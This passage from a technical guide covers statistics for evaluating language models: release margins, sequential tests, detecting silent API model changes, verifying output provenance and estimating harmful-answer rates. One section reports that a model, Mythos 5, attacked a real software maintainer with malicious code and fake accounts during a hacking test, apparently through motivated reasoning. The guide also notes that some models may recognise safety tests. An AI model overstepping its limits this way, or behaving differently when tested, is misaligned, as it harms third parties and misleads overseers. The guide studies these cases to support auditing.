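The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. Suppose 780 marks change on 7,800 questions, 429 for the worse and 351 for the better. The score drops by one point, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the drop is clearly significant. If the team had set a margin of two points, the new version still passes, because the whole interval is below two points. With a margin of one point, the result is inconclusive.

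Passing also takes a large sample. With a one-point margin and 10% of marks changing, a version exactly as good as the old one needs about 6,200 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. A version half a point worse is still acceptable, but it needs about 25,000 because it has only half a point to spare. A team that can't run that many questions has to choose a wider margin and acknowledge that a larger loss could pass.

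*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise level, rather than on a round number. It also uses a 95% interval, which is stricter than the 90% interval usually used in TOST.

With a margin m, there are three possible verdicts:

- Pass if the whole interval for the drop is below m.
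- Fail if the whole interval is above m.
- Otherwise, collect more data.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, applies the same rule to a pass rate with a required minimum of 85%. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has a pass rate of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The verdict is still inconclusive at 90 of 100, but at 180 of 200 the lower end of the interval rises just above 85% and the agent passes.

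A team can't keep adding trials and checking until the agent passes, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. It should either fix the stages in advance and use stricter limits at each one, or use a sequential test of the kind described below. It should also decide in advance what to do if the budget runs out before the test reaches a verdict. For a safety test, the sensible default is to keep the old version.

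### A worked case: disposition drift

An update can change a model's behavior without changing its benchmark accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) measured changes in dispositions, its term for stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

The test has 60 questions, each in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests. Half of the questions are about self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not need), and half are about accepting human oversight. A separate model labels every reply as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies. Kaplan computed the intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single wordings.

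The study first checked that the test detects no change when nothing has changed. Each of 40 set-ups answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. Most of the noise came from variability in the models' answers and only 2 to 16% from the labelling, so adding questions would improve precision much more than using a better judge.

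A test that always returned zero would pass that check, so Kaplan also needed models whose behaviour was known to have changed. Kaplan further trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The baseline was a copy trained only on correct advice, because any extra training can change behaviour. For example, training on correct advice alone reduced Qwen's refusals of harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off.

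| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift in self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked normal with reasoning on, but its rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower with reasoning off. Its internal activations had also moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful copy. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift at that dose. The gate has to cover every setting that users can choose, because a gate that tested only the default would have passed this model, and a customer who switched reasoning off to save money would have got the altered behaviour.

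Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. It was 3.2 points for the 75% copy with reasoning on, and 8.0 points for the 25% copy with reasoning off. The 4.7-point drift measured in the second case is therefore inconclusive, and is not evidence that a small dose is harmless.

Each disposition that matters needs its own margin, because an average over all of them can hide a large drop in one. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful copy's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18.

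When a result showed no drift, Kaplan gives the range of drift that the data could not exclude. For example, the 75% copy with reasoning on was within 3 points of the baseline on self-interest. That range is somewhat too narrow because it doesn't account for variation between servers, which was up to about 3 points for an unmodified model.

More importantly for a release gate, Kaplan calculated these ranges after seeing the data and had not fixed a limit in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. They state how large an effect the data rule out, but nobody committed beforehand to treating that size as acceptable. (Statisticians are working on tests that remain valid when the margin depends on the data, as in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026).)

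*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) set a margin of 0.3 points in advance for differences in output quality. A judge model rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B passed, with a difference of +0.01 points (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12). A 3-bit version lost 0.70 points and failed.

The results for individual subjects show how easily a non-significant difference can be mistaken for equivalence. The paper's abstract describes the 4-bit output as statistically indistinguishable from the original within 0.3 points in both English and Chinese. But the interval for Chinese ran from −0.42 to +0.10, which extends beyond the margin, and Kaplan's own table leaves that result undetermined. With 40 to 60 prompts per subject, the design could not even show that the unmodified model was equivalent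 to itself on four of the five subjects.

Both studies used one fixed judge for the versions they compared, so the judge's constant biases largely cancel, though it may still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. If the judge is a hosted model, an update to it can look like a change in the product. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, suggests having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. The product cannot affect those answers, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, this check identified an unannounced judge update in all 60 runs.

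### Testing every commit

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one release. But if a team runs the gate on every commit and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% over 20 harmless commits and 99% over 100. Engineers who see several false alarms a month soon learn to ignore the gate.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests. For 100 commits, each test uses a significance level of 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Each commit then needs about 17,000 questions, up from about 6,200, to keep an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop.

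Few teams would pay to run the full gate on every commit. It is cheaper to run a small suite on each commit to catch large failures, and the full gate once a night or once per release. When the full gate fails, engineers can search the commits since the last pass for the cause.

Wrong passes accumulate too. A version just bad enough that it should fail still has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer who resubmits it ten times has a 40% chance of getting it passed at least once. Small real losses can also add up over many releases, as small numerical errors can, so the team should again keep a fixed older version as a second baseline.

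That fixed baseline needs more than one run, because a single unusually good or bad run distorts every later comparison in the same direction. In a pilot for Kaplan's September study, different versions' scores on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49, largely because they shared one baseline answer. Averaging two baseline answers reduced the correlation to 0.12.

Checking a single comparison after each new result creates a different problem. Li simulated a common way of monitoring a judge, which repeats an ordinary 5% significance test on a rolling window after every new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

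Sequential tests let a team check results as they arrive. Li's test is based on betting. In a simple version for a release gate, the team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fifth of its current stake that the next changed mark will be for the worse. The stake is multiplied by 1.2 if it is, and by 0.8 if it is for the better. The team checks the stake after every mark and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. When the new version is no worse than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of a false alarm is no more than 5%, however long the test runs.

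If 60% of the changed marks are really for the worse, the stake grows by about 2% per changed mark on average and reaches 20 after about 150 of them. When 10% of marks change, reaching that point takes about 1,500 questions, and the score drops by two points. A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs about as many questions for an 80% chance of detecting this drop, but the sequential test can stop much sooner if the drop is larger.

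*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) adds a tolerance to a sequential test, so that a version can differ from the baseline by a permitted amount without raising an alarm. Testers still need to divide the error rate between commits, because each commit is a new comparison with its own 5% error rate.

### Unannounced changes behind an API

These gates all depend on the team knowing when something has changed. A customer who uses a model through an API often doesn't know, because the provider can update the model, quantize it or edit its hidden instructions without changing the model's name.

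The customer can look for such changes with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. In Model Equality Testing (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts and measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match. If nothing has changed, new answers resemble old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other. The tester can check whether a gap in similarity is larger than expected by chance by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a gap at least as large.

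Sampled text carries little information per token, so the method needs many long answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities instead in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so their method averages each token's value over a batch of requests and compares the averages from two periods with the same kind of shuffling test.

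To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 modified versions of each of five models, some trained for only one extra step. They scored each method by how often it ranked a modified model as more different from the original than an unmodified copy, where guessing would score 50%. Probability tracking scored 92% and Model Equality Testing 67%. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

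The team then monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights, whose users might expect stability. The providers confirmed none of the changes. Two providers that the researchers contacted did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that needs only the output text. The researchers search for short prompts on which the model gives different first tokens at temperature zero because the top tokens are nearly tied. These near-ties make outputs hard to reproduce, but they also help detect changes, because even a tiny change to the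 model can make it return the same token every time.

A single prompt is weak evidence, since two evenly tied tokens will give three identical answers in a row a quarter of the time. The chance that five such prompts all do this by coincidence is only about 0.1% (0.25⁵). With five prompts and three samples of each, the method scored 90% on a similar set of modified models, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the best alternative that uses only text. In 23 days it found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. The provider's public changelog corroborated one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had begun going to a 14-billion-parameter model.

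These methods can miss some changes. A provider could recognize the test prompts and answer them with the old model, and a change that only makes answers shorter may not affect the first token. The methods also compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show that it was serving the advertised model to begin with. *KBF* (2026) describes a test for this, which uses the model's official API as the reference.

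An alarm shows only that the outputs have changed. The cause may be a harmless new type of GPU or a different model. The customer needs the paired gate to find out whether quality has fallen, but the old version may be gone by then. A customer who depends on a hosted model should therefore run the full suite several times while the service is working well, and keep every answer and score for later comparison.

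## Safety audits that must check or reconstruct a particular output

Benchmark scores and regression gates summarise many outputs, but a safety auditor often has to judge a single one, such as a reply that seems to contain dangerous instructions or an agent's attempt to break into a computer outside its test environment. The auditor may ask whether the evaluator scored the output correctly, whether the stated model produced it, or why the model did what it did.

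| Question | What the auditor needs | Does the model have to run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the output scored correctly? | The full transcript, the scoring rules and any judge model's replies | No |
| Did the stated model produce it? | The exact tokens, the seed and settings, and the model's weights | Yes, usually once |
| Why did it happen? | Everything the model had read up to that point, and a way to run it from there | Yes, many times |

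### Checking a score from the stored transcript

A transcript is the full record of a run, including hidden instructions, the model's reasoning, every tool call and every result. To check a score, the auditor reads the transcript and applies the scoring rules again. If a judge model assigned the score, the auditor also needs the judge's prompt and reply. Running the tested model again would not help, because it might give a different answer that deserves a different score.

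With a hosted model, the transcript may be the only evidence that survives. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, conclude that researchers generally can't reproduce outputs exactly through a commercial API, and should treat them as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements. They propose a reporting standard for articles and their replication packages (the accompanying data and code). *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews done with AI, advises publishing full logs of prompts and responses where privacy allows.

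An archive also separates two checks that people often confuse, recomputing published figures and repeating a study with new outputs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, treats its stored measurements as the reference for its published numbers, and its code and protocol as the reference for anyone repeating the study on new models. Recomputing a published figure from stored outputs should reproduce it exactly, because only arithmetic is involved, but anyone who collects new outputs should expect agreement only within a margin. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests setting that margin in advance, for instance at two standard deviations around the original mean.

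Recomputing a figure can still fail if the researcher has not recorded every choice in the analysis. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own study by reanalysing its results, without any new measurements. In the original study, he had repeatedly asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, then ranked the models by how consistent their lists were.

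Sarkar measured some prompts in more than one round and needed a rule for which round to count. Two equally defensible rules gave different results for four of the eight models, and their overall figures differed by 7.1 percentage points.

Another analysis counted how many repeats a measurement needed to settle to within 0.05. The documentation described this tolerance as a proportion of the average, but the code treated it as an absolute number of list items. The lists averaged between 5.3 and 18 items, so the documented tolerance was 5 to 18 times as wide as the one in the code. Of 98 cases, 80 settled under the documented tolerance and 50 under the one in the code.

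Sarkar had also recorded a DeepSeek model as inaccessible. The audit found that the most likely cause was a timeout in his own software, but the provider had withdrawn the model by then, so he could not confirm this. Providers withdrew four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements. Because he started saving raw outputs only partway through, his analysis of what changed between runs omits one of the eight. An evaluator should save everything from the first run, including failed requests.

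Transcripts also let investigators look for problems that nobody thought to score at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among some runs with internet access that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious. Rerunning the tests could not have shown what the models had already done to other people's computers.

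An auditor who relies on a stored transcript has to trust whoever stores it. A developer can make later edits detectable by giving the auditor a cryptographic hash of the file straight after the run. The hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, but it can't show that the file was genuine in the first place.

### Did the stated model produce it?

A company that hosts somebody else's model may serve a cheaper version without disclosing it. A developer may test one version and release another, and anybody can make up a shocking reply and attribute it to a model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions showed only 61 to 72% agreement with a reference installation on rough measures of tool use.

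The simplest proof of origin is an exact rerun. The auditor loads the stated weights, recreates the set-up from the run record, uses the same prompt and seed, and compares the tokens. A match is strong evidence if the answer is long. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly faulty set-ups often still produced more than 95% of the same tokens as the correct one. At 95%, and treating positions as independent, a ten-token reply from the wrong set-up would match 60% of the time, but a 300-token reply would match only about once in five million. (At 99%, the longer reply would still match one time in 20.)

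A mismatch is much harder to interpret than a match. Rounding alone can make an honest provider's output differ from the rerun unless the original server used batch-invariant kernels, and the auditor learns little from comparing the texts beyond the first changed token.

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, avoids this problem by checking the stored answer directly instead of generating a new one. The verifier runs the prompt and the stored answer through a trusted copy of the model, which computes scores for every position in a single pass. At each position, the verifier works out which token the trusted copy would have picked and compares it with the stored one. An early difference can't affect later comparisons, because the scores are always computed from the stored text. The pass is also fast, since a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new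 text.

The provider needs to record only the output, the seed and the settings. Many engines, including vLLM, sample by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total, which is mathematically equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. The seed fixes these random numbers, so the verifier can regenerate them. If ℓ is a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature, the gap at each position is

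gap = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T g꜀)

where v is the token the verifier would have picked and c is the one in the stored answer. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.12 for "know" and 5.10 for "have", and the stored answer contains "have". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the stored answer contains a token with a total of 1.10, the gap is 4.02 and rounding is not a plausible explanation. The verifier caps very large gaps, so that one freak value can't dominate, and averages them over many tokens.

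To set the threshold, the verifier generates text on trusted hardware with every acceptable combination of GPU and software. These honest runs show how large the average gap can get from rounding alone, and the verifier flags a provider whose average gap is larger. Karvonen and colleagues tested thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches, using three models and about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

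With the two smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, the method reliably detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit attention cache, which is a subtler change. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, because those runs varied too much. It could reliably detect the change when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software.

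These figures limit what an auditor can conclude about a single output. A 300-token reply is long enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but few replies are long enough to reveal an 8-bit cache. Checks that need 5,000 to 10,000 tokens usually have to combine many replies, and the result then applies only to the whole batch. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test will flag about ten of every 1,000 genuine replies, so a flagged reply needs further checks before anyone makes an accusation.

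Choosing the honest runs requires deciding what counts as the same model. On the mixture-of-experts model, Hugging Face's software produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit cache in vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues judged these gaps too large to treat as harmless and left the Hugging Face runs out of the main analysis. Including them would make the test easier to pass. Developers and auditors should therefore agree on the acceptable set-ups before the check, for the same reason they fix a release margin in advance.

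### Recording internal activations

Verification needs far fewer tokens if the provider also records some of the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies each long list of activations by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to a few numbers but roughly preserves the distances between lists. The verifier recomputes the activations from the stored text, compresses them the same way, and measures the distance between its result and the provider's. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

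*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier method that records the 128 largest values in the final layer and their positions. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 megabytes per million tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models is too loose to catch small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a threshold to each model, they could detect 4-bit weights within a few tokens from the same recorded values.

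| Method | What the provider records | What the verifier recomputes | Tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Output, seed, settings | Scores for the stored text | About 300 |
| Activation-DiFR | Output, compressed activations | Activations for the stored text | 2 |
| TOPLOC | Output, largest activations | Activations for the stored text | A few, with a threshold fitted to the model |

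Activation records can prove that a model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. This matters in a safety dispute because a forger could write any text, run it through the correct model, and record genuine activations. Token-DiFR checks whether the model generated the text, provided that someone else fixed the seed beforehand. Otherwise, a person who wanted a particular short reply could try thousands of seeds until one produced it.

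Checking the text's probability without the seed is much weaker. Karvonen and colleagues took a model with 4-bit weights and adjusted its temperature until its text was, on average, as probable as the correct model's. A test based on average probability then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

These methods fall between exact and statistical checking. Token-DiFR checks a particular text token by token, using the same random draws, as an exact rerun would. But it allows differences of the size found between honest runs, so it has an error rate, like a statistical test. Purely statistical methods such as Model Equality Testing compare whole collections of answers and can't establish whether the model wrote a particular answer.

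All three methods in the table require the model's weights, so an outsider can't use them on a closed model without the developer's cooperation. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a developer prove that a computation was correct without sharing the weights, but they are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues discuss needs 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks.

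### Replaying an incident to find its cause

Proof that a model produced a harmful output does not explain why. The output might have been a one-in-a-thousand accident of sampling or what the model would nearly always do in that situation, and these call for different responses. To find out, an investigator can replay the incident from the log:

1. Restore the context exactly as it stood just before the act, token for token.
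2. Let the model continue from there many times, with a different seed each time.
3. Count how often the act recurs.
4. Change one piece of the context, such as an instruction or a fact, and repeat the count.

The context has to be identical, but the continuations should vary, because the investigator wants to know the range of things the model might have done. This is harder with an agent that uses tools, because the log contains only the tool results that the model originally received. If the model makes a different call in a continuation, the investigator has to supply the result, usually by simulating it, since connecting the model to real systems could repeat the harm.

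The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate such an incident in 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 during a test of models' hacking abilities. The models had internet access and were asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

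Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas". An obvious explanation was that it had mistaken them for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing the information available to the model.

The researchers resumed the task from a summary instead of the full original context. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers generated a summary of this kind from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and made up to 16 edits to it. The edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying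 the tool results. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the edits did not reduce how often it attacked, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

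Better evidence that the maintainer was real changed Mythos 5's answers to direct questions but had no visible effect on its actions, while an explicit prohibition had a large effect on them. If the model had only mistaken a person for a simulation, the evidence should have made it attack less. This does not prove that the model knew the target was real while it was attacking, since it sometimes still asserted that the maintainer was simulated after the edits had stated the opposite.

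Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached conclusions that would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. For example, it found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should occasionally support the opposite conclusion.

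Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, which is further evidence that the original act was not an isolated event.

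How often a replay reproduces an action depends on where the replay starts. From the beginning of the test, Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 9 runs, about a fifth of the total. From a summary written just before the malicious submission, it went ahead with the submission every time, even with 16 edits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 9 runs included other kinds of unsanctioned action. Replays from the start show how likely a model is to take unsanctioned action, while replays from later points can show when the outcome became nearly certain, and therefore where a warning or a monitor would have been needed to prevent it.

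A model may also notice that its tools are simulated and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results for this reason. In the 100 invented scenarios, its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Another model might also behave well in a replay only because it recognised a safety test. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement in later Claude models came from recognising tests.

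### What only an exact replay adds

Much of AISI's evidence was text the models wrote, either as reasoning or in answer to questions. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify this evidence, since it comes from the models under investigation. Internal activations could provide a partly independent check, for instance if investigators could reliably detect whether a model was representing its target as a real person. Investigators would need the activations behind the original output, because a new continuation might arrive at the same act through a different process.

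An investigator can recover most of this information from stored tokens. Feeding the original context and output back through the same weights, as in Token-DiFR, recomputes the model's activations at every position. These should match the originals apart from rounding, even if the original run used random sampling on a busy server. An exact replay would also recover the last digits, but these rarely affect an explanation of the model's behaviour.

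Rounding differences could matter if two tokens were nearly tied and rounding determined which one the model produced. The practical question would still be why the model gave the harmful token nearly the highest score. The recomputed activations and repeated sampling can help answer it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token through different sub-networks, so the recomputed activations might differ from the originals by more than rounding error. A developer can guard against this by logging the router's choices.

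Exact replay is most useful when the fault may lie in the software around the model. Anthropic's top-k bug in 2025 appeared only with certain batch sizes and surrounding operations. If that bug had caused a dangerous output, a recomputation on a clean installation would have shown that the stored token was an unlikely choice, but engineers would have had to recreate the batch and the original software to reproduce the bug.

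An exact replay can also regenerate unsaved parts of a run, such as hidden reasoning, if the prompt, the seed and all outside inputs are still available, but saving the tokens during the original run takes fewer resources.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines reproducibility as obtaining "consistent" results under the same conditions, so a developer could meet this definition if repeated evaluations agree within a stated margin, even if the model never produces the same text twice. The definition does not say how close the results have to be, so the developer has to choose a margin and defend it.

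The Code also requires reports of serious incidents to include a root-cause analysis. An identical rerun would not by itself explain the incident. A developer can restore the context and test possible causes, as AISI did, if it has kept the full transcript, but not if it has kept only the final output, even if its software is deterministic.

### Should exact replay be mandatory?

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues for a much stricter standard, though mainly for how developers build models. Hatta starts from reproducible builds, a practice in which anybody who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If a hacked build server inserted something, outsiders could detect it because their own builds would differ. Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so Hatta wants outsiders to be able to verify that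 the stated code, data and settings produce the stated model.

The same reasoning applies to a disputed output. If the output can be replayed exactly, auditors don't have to agree on how much difference to permit, and a developer can't hide a small change within that tolerance. Two auditors who don't trust each other can compare the result token by token. This is useful if a court or regulator has to decide whether a developer falsified a safety test.

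But requiring every output to be replayable would be expensive. Deterministic kernels slow the server down, and the developer would have to preserve old weights, software and compatible hardware for as long as the requirement lasted. Half of Sarkar's models disappeared in ten weeks, so long-term preservation would be a considerable change from current practice. To replay ordinary users' conversations, the developer would also have to keep private prompts that it might otherwise delete.

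The auditor would also need access, because a developer's own claim that it replayed an output and got a match proves nothing to an outsider. The auditor must either run the weights or supervise someone who does. AISI and Anthropic arranged limited access for their investigation. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for its own review.

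Even so, AISI could not establish why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked information about the training. An exact replay would have given them the same transcript. They would probably have learned more from the training records or earlier versions of the model.

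A narrower obligation seems better justified. Developers could keep full transcripts and seeds for all safety evaluations, preserve the weights of every version they test or release, and let an approved auditor run those versions under confidentiality. That would be enough to check scores, apply a test like Token-DiFR, and replay incidents by sampling. Regulators could require exact replay only for evaluations that decide whether a developer may release a model. Those evaluations have few enough outputs to run on slower, deterministic software, and they give developers the strongest incentive to substitute another model.

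## Estimating how often a model behaves unsafely

To judge how likely a model is to cause harm, an auditor needs to estimate a rate, and an identical rerun gives no information about it. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 70% of the time and gives harmful instructions 30% of the time, depending on its first token. With greedy decoding, the model will refuse on every rerun and look safe. If 1,000 users send the request to a product that samples at a temperature of 1, about 300 will get the instructions.

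*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). For each request, a judge model graded one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 samples |
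|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows that a greedy test misses most of the requests that can get a harmful answer. It does not measure the rate of harmful answers, because a request that gets one only one time in 10,000 still has a 63% chance of being counted.

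### How stable refusals are

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

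Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and changed only the seed, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Both figures would probably be higher with more than five seeds.

More label changes don't necessarily mean more harm. The rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. The changes were concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average share of prompts whose label changed from 24.9% to 11.4%.

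Larsen also checked how often a few runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label as the majority of all five runs at that temperature.

| Temperature | One run per prompt | Three runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When Larsen pooled all 20 settings, a single run matched the majority 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one run per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

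This advice suits someone who needs one typical label per prompt, but not an auditor estimating risk. The 98.7% figure measures agreement with other greedy runs, not what users get from a product that samples. A majority label can also hide harmful answers. If a request has a 30% chance of a harmful answer, a single run looks safe 70% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 78%, and a vote of five 84%. Because adding runs makes a "safe" label more likely for this request, an auditor should report how many answers were harmful instead of the majority label.

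### Separating judge errors from changes in the model

A label can change because the model gave a different answer or because the judge marked the same answer differently. Larsen could separate the two causes where all five greedy answers to a prompt were identical. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to each of 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them.

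The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature zero. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, although prompts with identical answers may not be typical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Evaluators can remove this noise by storing one label for each distinct answer and reusing it.

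A consistent label can still be wrong. On the same 35,005 answers, one judge found full compliance in 5.6% and another in 8.3%. Rerunning the judges would not show which was closer to the truth, and Larsen had no human labels to check their labels against. The study also does not establish whether larger models, or prompts designed as jailbreaks, would show the same instability.

Judge errors matter most when harm is rare. If h is the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

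observed rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

With h = 0.1%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer, about 33 out of 3,000. To estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses, an auditor can include some known harmful answers among those it grades.

False alarms also add up when a test counts a request as unsafe after a single flagged answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. A scorer that looked only for refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate, because every request had at least one answer without such a phrase. Other scoring methods gave sharply different rates for the same answers.

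### What a clean test can rule out

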